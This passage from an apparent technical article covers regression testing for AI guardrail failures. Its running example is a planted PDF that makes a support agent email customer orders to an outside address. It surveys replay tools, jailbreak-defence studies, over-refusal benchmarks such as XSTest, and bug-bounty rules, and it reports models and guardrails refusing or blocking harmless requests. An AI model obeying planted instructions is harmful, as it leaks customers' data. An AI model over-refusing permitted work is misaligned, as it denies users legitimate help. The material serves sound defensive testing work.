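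In a more demanding experiment, Chawla and Koul tested whether the cut-point tests would detect mistakes in the guards. They generated 192 mutants, copies of the guarded tools with one small change each, such as "greater than" replaced by "greater than or equal to". A test kills a mutant if its verdict on the mutant differs from its verdict on the correct fix. The cut-point tests killed 51 mutants, and the tests with full stubbing killed none.

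Of the 141 surviving mutants, 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label, and still blocked the action. No test built from these recordings could have detected the other 110. They changed code that the recorded input never reached, or altered the guard without changing its decision on that input. None of the survivors let the recorded unsafe action through, so the tests met the minimum requirement for a regression case. But 57% of the mutants were undetectable because each recording contains only one input.

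The support agent's recording would have the same limitation. It contains one outside address, in the main recipient field. The replay would still pass if the permission check didn't cover addresses in the copy field, or if it blocked all email, including a confirmation that a customer had asked for. Ordinary tests with other addresses and fields would find the first mistake, and a recording of the benign twin would find the second.

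The study's main limitation is that simple deterministic programs stand in for the models in all six agents. Twenty full replays gave identical results, but twenty fresh runs should have done the same because the simulated models are deterministic. Stored outputs from a real model should replay just as reliably. The benchmark does not show how a real model would behave in the live part of a replay, or how often ordinary changes to an agent would trigger the call-count check. It also includes no loops, retries or teams of agents, and Chronicle does not yet record parallel tool calls.

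Simulated models also make the tests look faster and cheaper than they would be in practice. All six cut-point tests take 3.6 milliseconds in total, whereas a real agent would have to wait and pay for each live model call. Chawla and Koul found no detectable slowdown when recording a small real model on a laptop.

### A repair or a luckier rerun

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined whether methods that appear to repair a failed run correct the original mistake or just get a luckier rerun. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents with different roles work together, using a real model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, at temperature 0. Of the 600 runs, 536 did not complete the task correctly. These were ordinary mistakes rather than guardrail failures, but the same question arises when a team confirms a security fix.

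The SymTrace system records model and tool calls, replays the run up to a chosen step, and then continues live. Its check is stricter than Chronicle's call-count check because it compares the content of each request with the recorded one and stops at the first difference.

Luan and colleagues first tried to reproduce the original mistakes. Restarting the task from the beginning reproduced the same mistake 68% of the time, and replaying the run up to the step where it occurred raised this to 81%. Restarting reproduced the mistake three times in a row 41% of the time, compared with 52% for replaying. The benefit of replaying was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could replay two or three steps, as in most cases, and about 26 points when it could replay nine or more.

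The live part of a replay could still diverge from the original run. In one replay, Wikipedia's server rejected a request it had originally answered. The model that judged whether two mistakes were the same also added some noise. A check of 72 of its verdicts confirmed five errors, all of them real reproductions that it had missed.

The next experiment compared three ways of repairing a run, with up to three attempts each. Simply starting again repaired 37 of the 536 runs. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 23, and adding a critic agent repaired 20. Someone who tested only the critic might have credited it with 20 repairs, although starting again did at least as well.

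Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each with nothing changed, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A run can reach the correct answer without fixing an earlier mistake. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the pages they extracted did not contain the data. In a plain rerun, the agent correctly answered 30%, but its response included an admission that it had relied on general weather patterns.

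SymTrace allows a more targeted repair. A detector looks for a suspicious step, such as a repeated action that makes no progress. The system then replays the run up to that step, adds advice about the problem, and continues live. A single attempt repaired 20% of the runs, compared with under 4% when the system intervened at a random step without evidence from the detector. The replayed steps were the same as in the original run, so chance variation in them cannot explain this difference. Chance could still have affected the steps after the intervention, as it could in the coding-agent replays by Wang and colleagues. Luan and colleagues also tested the choice of step and the advice together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

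To isolate the effect of the advice, they would have needed a control group that resumed at the same step without it. The shop could include one in its own tests. Suppose the developers change the order lookup so that its results include a warning against sending them to outside addresses. They could replay the leak up to the second model call, then continue live 20 times with the warning and 20 times without it. If the agent sends the email in 14 of the runs without the warning and 2 of the runs with it, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

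This works only for changes that take effect after the replayed part. New system instructions reach the model from its first call, so the developers have to test them in complete live runs. In a partial replay, they also have to restore any outside data the live part needs. A recorded message that a tool created an order doesn't put the order back in the database. Even a careful record may leave the model version uncertain. Luan and colleagues recorded the model name they requested but could not confirm which version the server ran.

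### What live reruns and replays can test

Live reruns measure how often the model produces the forbidden outcome under the current settings. Replaying a recorded model output tests whether the surrounding code handles it safely. The choice between them depends on what the team has changed.

| Change to the support agent | Suitable test | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check on outgoing email | Cut-point replay with the email tool live | One per recording |
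| Fixed-rule filter on uploaded documents | Cut-point replay with the filter live | One per recording |
| Warning added to the result of the order lookup | Replay up to the second model call, then live | Many |
| New sentence in the system instructions | Live from the start | Many |
| New model version | Live from the start | Many |
| New order of steps or extra tool calls | Live from the start, then a new recording | Many |

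One run is enough for the first two rows because their results depend only on ordinary code, which gives the same answer each time. The number of runs needed for the live rows depends on the failure rate and severity of the case.

A team that relies only on live reruns may never test its permission check. Suppose a new model is much better at ignoring planted instructions and tries to send the email in only 1% of runs. The chance that it tries at least once in 20 live runs is 18%. If a colleague has accidentally disabled the permission check, the suite will most likely pass anyway. A replay makes the dangerous request every time, so it would reveal the mistake on the first run.

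The replay covers only the recorded route to the leak, so it can't show whether the planted text still works through another tool, such as one that creates support tickets. The shop therefore needs both the replay and the live test for this case. It can run the replay after every code change, and the live test whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.

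## Experiments on whether a fix holds beyond the reported wording

Suppose the shop's developers respond to the leak with a filter that rejects any uploaded document containing sentence 6, which contains the outside address. They rerun the saved document 59 times, and the agent never sends the email. This rules out a failure rate above 5%, but only for that document, which passes because it contains the exact string the filter blocks. An attacker who changes one character of the address gets past the filter, as attackers have done with real fixes, and the agent then leaks data as often as before.

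### Four ways to widen a case

One way to widen the case is to forbid an outcome instead of a specific text. For the saved case, the check used in shrinking should look beyond the exact address and flag any message that sends the test account's order data to anyone except the customer, including anyone copied. It should search for several invented facts, such as an order number, an unusual product name and an exact price, because the agent might describe an order without quoting its number.

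The team can also vary details that the attack doesn't depend on. The planted document is a PDF that names a customer and an outside address, and each of these details can become a slot in a template. Six addresses, four file types, five customer questions and three positions for the planted text give 360 variants. The team might save 20 of them, chosen so that every value appears at least once. Translation, encoding and paraphrase can produce more variants. As with any edited document, the team should first confirm that each variant's test fails on the vulnerable version. Using variants also makes up for a weakness in Chronicle, where over half of the mutants were undetectable because each recording contained only one input.

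Some variants should stay hidden from whoever writes the fix, because a developer who sees all 20 may write a fix that works for little else. A colleague could keep back eight and report only how many fail. The hidden variants should differ substantially from the visible ones, for example by using a file type that no visible variant uses. Once the developer has studied a hidden variant, the colleague has to replace it with an unused combination from the template.

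With a limited number of runs, it is usually better to test more variants than to repeat each one more often. Suppose a fix misses a quarter of all variants, and the agent still leaks data in 70% of runs on those. If the team runs eight hidden variants five times each, all 40 runs will be clean about 10% of the time, mostly because the fix happens to cover all eight. If it runs 40 hidden variants once each, that falls to about 0.05%. These figures assume that the variants are a random sample. Variants from a template are more alike than a random sample would be, so the real advantage is smaller.

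The last addition is the benign twin, a return form that asks for a confirmation, which exposes a filter that rejects every document. The twin should vary in the same ways as the attack. If every attack were a PDF and every twin a plain text file, a filter could block all PDFs and still appear to work.

The table shows how four possible fixes would do on each part of the widened case.

| Fix | Original document | Visible variants | Hidden variants | Benign twins |
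|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks the reported address | Clean | Some leak | Some leak | Served |
| Filter that blocks every address in the visible variants | Clean | Clean | Some leak | Served |
| Filter that blocks any document with an email address | Clean | Clean | Clean | Declined |
| Permission check that allows only the customer's registered address | Clean | Clean | Clean | Served |

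The original document can't distinguish between these fixes, and only the permission check does well in every column.

The team should also record which guardrail, if any, stopped each variant, since a variant may fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated refusals by an added guardrail from refusals by the model behind it. The guardrail's share was 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99%, depending on what text it was given. Counting the two separately needs no extra runs, because a blocked request never reaches the model. If the shop's new filter can't read one of the four file types, the agent may still ignore the planted instruction in most of those runs, and without separate counts the filter would appear partly successful even though it had no effect.

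### Paired prompts and over-blocking

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the best-known set of paired prompts, *XSTest*, by hand. It has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, in ten groups, such as words with two meanings and violence in video games. The researchers then made the smallest edits that would turn each safe question into an unsafe one, so "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". There are only 200 unsafe questions because some are paired with two safe ones.

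The researchers tested three models, two of them both with and without system instructions that emphasised safety. They labelled every reply by hand. The table combines full and partial refusals.

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, with safety instructions | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B, without | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 18.8% | 96.5% |
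| Mistral 7B, without | 1.6% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

The instructions appear to make no difference to how Llama 2 handled unsafe questions, but they doubled its unnecessary refusals of safe ones. They made Mistral much safer, but also noticeably increased its refusals of safe questions. A team that adds a sentence to its system instructions after an incident is making the same kind of change, and needs results on both safe and unsafe questions to judge it. These models are three years old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

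The results also show why details such as names should vary. With its safety instructions, Mistral refused to justify discrimination against several groups, including Romani people, but complied with nearly identical requests about disabled people. A saved case that named only one group could have missed this. Röttger and colleagues think the models were reacting to individual words rather than the meaning of the whole question.

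Checks for benign twins can also give wrong results. When the researchers replaced their own labels with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases, it counted GPT-4's answer to a question about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry. For the support agent, checking that the confirmation arrived in the customer's test mailbox is safer. Developers who need more twins could build them from words that trigger wrong refusals, as Zhou and colleagues did.

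Over-blocking also matters for agents that carry out tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that plan physical tasks and found that wrongly blocked requests were the main reason agents completed fewer safe tasks. With the least disruptive guardrail, the agent completed 63.8% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed guardrails against jailbreaks and criticised evaluations for concentrating on blocked attacks. They recommend also reporting the share of harmless requests that a guardrail blocks and its running cost.

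### Fixes built from one example

A team that has just received a report often has only one example of the attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a defence can generalise from so few examples. They gave the defence one or a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies. They then tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies for other harmful requests, and on an unseen, altered version of each strategy, which works much like a hidden variant.

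For all five defences, a language model first wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy, a step the researchers call proliferation. One defence used the examples and imitations to write text patterns for a filter. Another retrained the guard, a separate model that screens inputs. Of the other three, one trained a simple classifier, one showed the guard similar past attacks, and one added protective text to each user's message.

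After retraining on one example per strategy, the guard cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% on average across three target models, and that of altered attacks by 93.6%. The pattern filter reduced the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but lost much more of its effectiveness on altered ones than the guard did. Testing only familiar attacks would have led a team to underestimate the difference between the two defences.

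When the researchers retrained the guard on the single examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting familiar and altered ones together. With the full set of imitations, about 1.3% did. For the pattern filter, the imitations only halved the attack success rate. More varied examples therefore help most when the defence can generalise beyond exact strings.

All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, with the smallest increase for the retrained guard. The guard's advantage is probably overstated, because its training data included harmless requests from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied the harmless requests in the test. The test requests were also ordinary, and few would have resembled an attack closely enough to work as benign twins. The altered attacks were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the new defences. Peng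 and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might exploit knowledge of how a defence updates itself. They also consider rapid response insufficient where a single harmful output could do serious damage, as it could for the shop if one email can leak a customer's orders.

### AdaptiveGuard

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the response by building a guard that would notice new kinds of attack and learn from them. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant runs on a language model. In a preliminary test, the existing guard Llama Guard 8B blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. When the researchers disguised the same requests in three ways, it blocked only 50%, 20% and 12%.

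AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier (137 million parameters) that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. It also measures how far each prompt lies from its training data. If the distance is above a threshold, the system treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and uses it to update only a small part of the model, to preserve what the guard has already learned.

The researchers applied ten types of jailbreak to 1,050 harmful requests in total, and the system flagged over 95% of the resulting prompts as unfamiliar. For each type, they held back 50 of the flagged prompts for testing and fed the others to the guard one at a time. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard trained the same way. Some harder types took up to 38 updates.

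These scores don't show whether the guard learned to recognise harmful requests or just the formats they came in. Every update used an unsafe prompt, and every test prompt in a new format was unsafe, so a guard that blocked everything in an unfamiliar format would have a perfect detection rate. Testing a few harmless requests in the same ten formats would have shown which it had learned.

To see whether the updates damaged earlier performance, the researchers used 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe and 314 safe. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of blocked prompts that were unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe prompts that the guard blocked:

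$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

AdaptiveGuard's median score after its updates was 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard 8B. The difference looks modest because a guard that simply blocked all 954 prompts would have an F1 score of about 80%, counting unsafe prompts as the class to detect. Its recall would be 100% and its precision 67%. When the researchers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead of a small part, it detected every new attack and scored 80% on the ordinary prompts. A guard that blocked nearly everything would produce the same results, though other patterns of error could also give that score. Separate figures for unsafe and safe prompts would avoid this ambiguity.

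Yang and colleagues also updated one copy of the guard on all ten attack types in sequence. The guard detected every held-out attack, but they tested each type just after the guard had learned it. A regression test would retest the first type after the tenth update.

### Guardrails updated from real failures

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes both harmless counterparts and tests of earlier fixes. Since April 2026, the system has updated the security company Sangfor's guardrail product, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

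An update begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a failure and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, half harmful and half harmless. If the failure is a new style of jailbreak, the system rewrites both harmful and harmless requests in that style. If it is a new harmful topic, the harmless half covers the same topic. For example, a request for help with gambling is matched with a request for material that discourages it. If the harmless text were unrelated, the guardrail could tell the two halves apart by topic alone.

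A program then releases the retrained model only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95% and its score on every earlier threat has dropped by no more than 5 percentage points since the previous version. If the score on the new threat is below 90%, the system writes new training data. Results in between lead to another round of training. The second release condition is a regression test. It could let small losses accumulate over many updates, but after six updates the final model scored at least 96% on all six threats in the published evaluation.

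Two of the threats show what the harmless half of a test adds.

| Threat | Version | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Help with gambling | Retrained | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play | Retrained | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original guardrail caught almost every role-play attack but also blocked two thirds of harmless role-play. A test made only of attacks would have missed this overblocking and shown almost no improvement after the update.

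The test conversations came mainly from real traffic and were kept separate from the training examples. Ming and colleagues also tested the guardrail on three sets of attacks designed by other researchers. The original version scored 71% to 82% on these, and the final version scored 92% to 97%. This is good evidence that the fixes cover more than the reported wording, although the system's developers, several of them at Sangfor, ran the evaluation.

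AdaptiveGuard, which they also tested, came fairly close on the three jailbreak styles but scored only 19% and 70% on two kinds of misinformation. Those prompts looked like ordinary text, so its detector never triggered an update. An automatic search for unusual inputs therefore can't replace reports from users and customers.

Sangfor's system took 16 to 24 hours per update, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In its first two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats and passed the other to the security staff after two failed attempts. The company kept human confirmation partly because it makes the system harder to manipulate with false reports.

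Real deployments also provide variants that no developer could have seen. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) treats deployment as a sequence of tasks in which feedback from one task can change an agent's safeguards only for later tasks. A team can apply this to its own records by developing a fix from reports received up to a certain date and testing it on later reports. This avoids relying on variants that are similar because they came from one template, but the team may have to wait months for enough reports.

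### The adaptive attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from CAISI, a centre within NIST, both conclude that fixed test sets overstate protection against an attacker who adapts. Hidden variants have the same limitation because they don't change in response to the fix, while an attacker can study the new guardrail and look for whatever it misses.

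A passing regression case shows only that a known failure has not returned. If all 40 variants of the planted document come out clean, the shop can say that this leak has not come back in the tested forms and settings, but not that the agent resists prompt injection. Röttger and colleagues limit the claims for their own prompts in the same way, since a wrong answer shows a specific weakness but a good score doesn't show general strength.

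The smaller claim is still worth testing, because attackers can reuse old attacks with almost no effort. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, and some families of attack worked across models and situations. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A team switching to a cheaper and less resistant model should therefore rerun every attack that worked on the old one.

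Finding new weaknesses requires people or programs that attack the current version and change their approach when an attack fails. The results need to be reported separately from those of rerunning old attacks, which will normally improve each time the developers fix something, even if new attacks are just as easy to find.

### How wide is too wide

A broad test case can be too vague to be useful. Suppose the shop replaces its email case with one that forbids any leak of customer data, through any tool, under any attack. If a run fails, the developers won't know whether someone removed the permission check, the document filter stopped reading PDFs, or an attacker's document caused a leak through a route that nobody had ever closed, which wouldn't be a regression.

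A wide case's overall failure rate, like a suite's average, can hide a complete failure. If the filter stops working for PDFs, and PDFs make up 4 of the 20 variants, a 70% failure rate on those four adds only 14 percentage points to the overall rate. Averages also ignore differences in harm. In one of CAISI's tests, the average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57%, with sending a harmless email to a stranger given the same weight as stealing files and demanding a ransom.

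*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns mistakes reported by users into written rules for a guard model. Broad rules carry over to new situations but can be wrong in some of them. For example, sharing information with a colleague is usually fine for routine coordination but may be wrong if the information concerns a client's insurance. The system therefore adds narrower rules where similar reports call for opposite decisions. Its average F1 score on three benchmarks was 96.2% with the narrower rules and 93.1% without them.

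The system also gives little weight to broad rules with little evidence behind them. If $s$ reports have supported a rule and none has contradicted it, a cautious estimate of its accuracy is

$$a_{\min} = \delta^{1/(s+1)}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true accuracy is lower, assuming that every accuracy was equally likely at the start. With $\delta$ at 5%, one supporting report gives an estimate of 22%, and ten give 76%. This caution matters more when some reports are wrong. When the researchers reversed the labels on a fifth of the reports, the average score was 91.7% with this kind of estimate and 85.4% when the system used every rule it retrieved.

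These experiments measured rules for blocking requests, but similar caution makes sense for test cases. One report is weak evidence about which other documents exploit the same weakness. The shop could start by varying details that clearly shouldn't matter, such as names, addresses and file types, then widen the case as new reports show other forms of the attack.

The team can decide whether a variant belongs in a case by asking whether the same fix should stop it. A planted document that makes the agent email the orders to a different outside address belongs in the email case, because the permission check should block that too. If the document instead makes the agent copy the orders into a public support ticket, the email check can't stop it, so this variant needs a separate case with its own fix and benign twin. Within each case, the team should count results separately by file type and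 other important variables, so that if a filter stops reading PDFs, the PDF results show it.

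## Surveys of reporting channels, and the record a case needs

A team has to reproduce a failure before it can shrink, replay or widen the case. When a report comes from outside, this depends on what the reporter supplied, which is usually what a form or a set of rules requires. Reporting forms and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for security findings, therefore affect which failures become regression cases and how much the team has to reconstruct.

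### What reporting forms collect

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting failures of AI products. Some are run by AI developers, and others by security coordinators, such as the US agency CISA, or by public databases of AI incidents. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people who file reports and people who receive them.

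The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. The table shows 7 of the 12 forms. Some field counts are ranges because certain fields appear only after particular answers.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI, content reports | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Anthropic, vulnerability reports | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
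| Google, AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty for generative AI | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| CISA, security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS, attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | 19 |

The number of fields is a poor guide to a form's usefulness. OpenAI's 7-field form covers more kinds of information than its longer form for content reports. The comparison leaves out anything a reporter adds in a free-text box, so a careful report on a short form can still be complete. Longpre and colleagues count instructions for reproducing a problem separately from evidence that it happened. A team needs both, since a screenshot of leaked orders proves the leak but doesn't include steps the team can rerun.

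Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it and where the reporter is. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. The reporter's location matters because laws differ from place to place. Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

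An outside reporter may not know these details. The researcher who found the support agent's leak could see the chat window but not the system instructions, the model version or the tool calls. The shop's logs contain all three, if it keeps them. Some developers asked for a way to identify the session in which a failure happened. A session number and a time would probably be more useful to the shop than a dozen extra questions.

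Security researchers warned that too many required fields on a form would discourage reports, while developers wanted enough detail to act on. Longpre and colleagues built their own system, also called FLARE-AI, as a compromise. It requires six fields, offers up to 30 and hides questions that don't apply. Reproduction steps, session identifiers and statistics on the failure are optional, so a valid report can lack what a regression case needs.

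The sample report in the paper has such gaps. It describes how someone extracted part of a model's internal weights through OpenAI's API. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but according to its description, the extracted weights came from two other models, ada and babbage. The reproduction steps summarise the mathematics and refer to code kept elsewhere, and the report omits how many tries the attack took. A developer would probably have to write back to the reporter before rerunning the attack.

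Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the version released in July as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Some of the surveyed forms have also changed. Anthropic (2026) has closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and directs researchers to its bug bounty.

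### What bounty programmes accept

Bounty programmes have stricter requirements than most reporting forms because they have to decide whom to pay. Mozilla announced in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) that reports about the Firefox browser must include a simple, reproducible test case to earn a reward. It is usually clear what "reproducible" means for a browser crash, but when an AI application fails only in some runs, a programme has to decide how often the failure must occur to count as reproducible.

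OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. The support agent's leak, which worked 7 times in 10, would meet that standard. General jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. OpenAI may also reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

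Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 doesn't set a percentage. A report needs reproducible steps and a working demonstration, and Anthropic pays nothing if the report is too vague for it to reproduce the issue. The programme covers infrastructure and code. People report jailbreaks and harmful content by email instead, with enough detail for the company to replicate them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes another channel, for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

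Whether an attack qualifies for Google's programme seems to depend on what it achieves. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But according to heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, a prompt injection qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account. Both reports can be true if Google pays for the unauthorised change and not for the injection itself. Longpre and colleagues, who looked at the form in January 2026, found three of Google's four categories of prompt attack in scope, with harmful content going to other channels.

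0DIN accepts jailbreaks and covers models from many companies. Its October 2026 terms require an original, unpublished bug that affects the latest available generation of a model. A bug in an application must start with a prompt injection and end in an unauthorised action, such as reading or changing data. In its *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide*, 0DIN asks for the prompts, responses, model and interface, which is most of what a team needs for a first rerun.

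The guide also contains thresholds of 70% and 80%, which measure how much forbidden content a reply contains, not how often the result can be reproduced. In the copyright test, for example, the reply has to overlap by at least 80% with a reference passage from a Harry Potter novel. A regression case needs a well-defined check like this, but a jailbreak that passes it once in fifty tries gets the same score as one that passes every time.

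A suite built only from bounty reports would have the same gaps as these rules. It would contain few general jailbreaks from OpenAI's or Anthropic's main programmes, and 0DIN's rule about the latest generation makes reports on older models less likely, although many companies still use those models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* also excludes some topics for some models, such as illicit substances for most of the Anthropic models it lists. A suite may therefore lack cases on a topic because nobody was paying for reports on it.

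### Rare but severe failures

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many tries the 50% threshold is based on. With few tries, whether an attack near the threshold qualifies is largely luck. Suppose a reviewer runs an attack ten times and accepts the report if the attack succeeds at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 70% would be accepted 95% of the time, one at exactly 50% only 62% of the time, and one at 20% about 3% of the time.

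A threshold like this makes sense for deciding whom to pay, because reviewers can't spend a day on every report that might be a fluke. It makes less sense for deciding what to fix. A planted document that makes the support agent leak orders in 2% of runs would miss the threshold but could expose many customers, while a flaw that reveals part of the system instructions in 60% of runs would meet it and do much less harm.

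The rule may also change what reporters send. Someone who sees a leak in 2 of 10 tries has a reason to keep rewording the attack until it works more often. The stronger version makes a better regression test because the leak shows up in fewer runs, but the original may have worked for a different reason. The shop could ask reporters to include earlier versions, with the number of tries and leaks for each, and could accept reports of serious leaks however rarely they occur.

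Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks makes more allowance for unreliable attacks. It adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Inconsistent results can lower the first score, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the ones that work. Reviewers can't lower the final rating below the calculated score, but they can raise it if a single output is severe enough, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

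Barton-Cooper and Gleave support this scale but object that developers otherwise grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria and have an interest in low ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have interests too, since both work in organisations that study such failures and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. A team that handles its own reports can avoid part of the problem by recording the failure rate and the severity separately and giving a written reason for the severity.

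Testing a rare failure live takes many runs, but a recording of one failing run is enough to test a permission check by cut-point replay.

### The fields of the record

A report from any of these channels is only a starting point for a case. The team has to add details the reporter couldn't know, and others that only became available once the fix was ready.

**Source and dates.** The record should state who reported the failure, through which channel, and whether it was a finding or an incident. It should give the dates of both the failure and the report, because the model may have changed in between. It should also note whether the attack is already public. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, but only Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates fixes across companies, ask for it. A public attack may also end up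 in a model's training data. The exact text could then stop working while close variants still succeed.

A person should confirm the failure before it becomes a case, and the record should name that person. In Giskard's tutorial, a customer with blonde hair and fair skin asks for a beauty product for women. The bot recommends suitable make-up, and the judging model flags this as a stereotype, though many people would consider it good service. The tutorial advises readers to check whether the verdict is right, but its repaired instructions for the bot still forbid recommendations based on personal characteristics. A shop that saved this verdict as a regression case would have a test that rewards over-blocking.

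Bounty rules often settle in advance how a report may be reused. Anthropic's policy gives the company full rights to use a report to address vulnerabilities, including by sharing details with third parties. 0DIN's terms let Mozilla use all submissions. A private regression test seems to fall well within such permissions, but publishing the attack in an open benchmark might not. An organization without a bounty policy should ask the researcher whether it may keep the attack, pass it to the model's provider and publish it later. Confidentiality agreements can also restrict the reporter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological-risk bounties leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models.

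**Inputs and settings.** The team saves the original input, the reduced input, and the settings that could have affected the failing run. It should also record which model and check it used to reduce the input.

**Forbidden outcome and check.** Academic researchers asked Longpre and colleagues for a field describing what the system should have done, next to what it did. In a regression case, what the system should have done becomes the benign twin's expected result, and what it did becomes the forbidden outcome. The record should also include the check and its version number, because correcting the check later can change the failure rate even when the application hasn't changed.

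**Run counts.** The team should record the number of failing runs and total runs for both the unfixed and the fixed version, with the dates of the runs. A percentage alone doesn't show how many runs it is based on. For example, 7 failures in 10 runs and 70 in 100 are both 70%, but the 100 runs put the true rate between 60% and 79% at 95% confidence, a much narrower range than 10 runs can give.

The record should link to the exact change that **fixed the problem**, so that a developer who wants to remove an odd-looking permission check can see why it exists. Several cases can share one fix. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic was working on a broad fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix covered them. A team that closes reports this way should still save a case from each one and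 run them all after the fix, since a supposed duplicate may have a different cause.

Each case needs an **owner** who investigates when it fails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe what can happen when it's unclear who is responsible for a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a jailbreak that worked across many harmful topics to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI, and received only an automated reply. Failures of an internal test can also go unanswered if they're sent to a shared inbox. A team is a safer owner than one person, who may leave.

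Each rerun adds a date, a model version and a count to the case's record. These entries show when someone last ran the case and whether its results are slowly getting worse, which "pass" verdicts alone would hide.

### Seeing the case fail first

If nobody has seen a case fail on the unfixed version, a pass on the fixed version proves little, because the case may be unable to fail. For example, it will keep passing if the agent can't open the document, the test account has no orders, or the check searches for a misspelt product name.

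More runs don't solve this. Let $b$ be the chance that a newly built case can't fail because of such a mistake, and let $p$ be the failure rate of a working case on the unfixed version. If the fix does nothing at all, the chance of $n$ clean runs is

$$P(n\text{ clean runs}) = b + (1-b)(1-p)^n$$

The first term does not depend on $n$. If one new case in five has such a mistake and working cases fail in 70% of runs, a useless fix has just over a 20% chance of producing ten clean runs, and a thousand runs would hardly lower that chance. If the team has already seen the case fail at the expected rate in the same test environment, $b$ is close to zero. A useless fix would then have about a 1 in 170,000 chance of producing ten clean runs.

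The comparison works best if the team runs both versions in the same environment, with the fix as the only difference. If the old version no longer exists, for example because the provider has withdrawn the model, the team can remove the fix from a test copy of the current application. If the case fails there, it is a valid test of that fix. If it passes, either the new model resists the attack or the case is broken, and the team should record the case as unconfirmed.

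A case can also break later. Someone might replace the test mailbox with one that the test can't read, and every later run would pass even if there was a leak. To catch this after a change to the test environment, the team can switch off the permission check in a test copy and replay the recorded leak, which should make the test fail. This takes one run and no model calls if the replay stops after the email.

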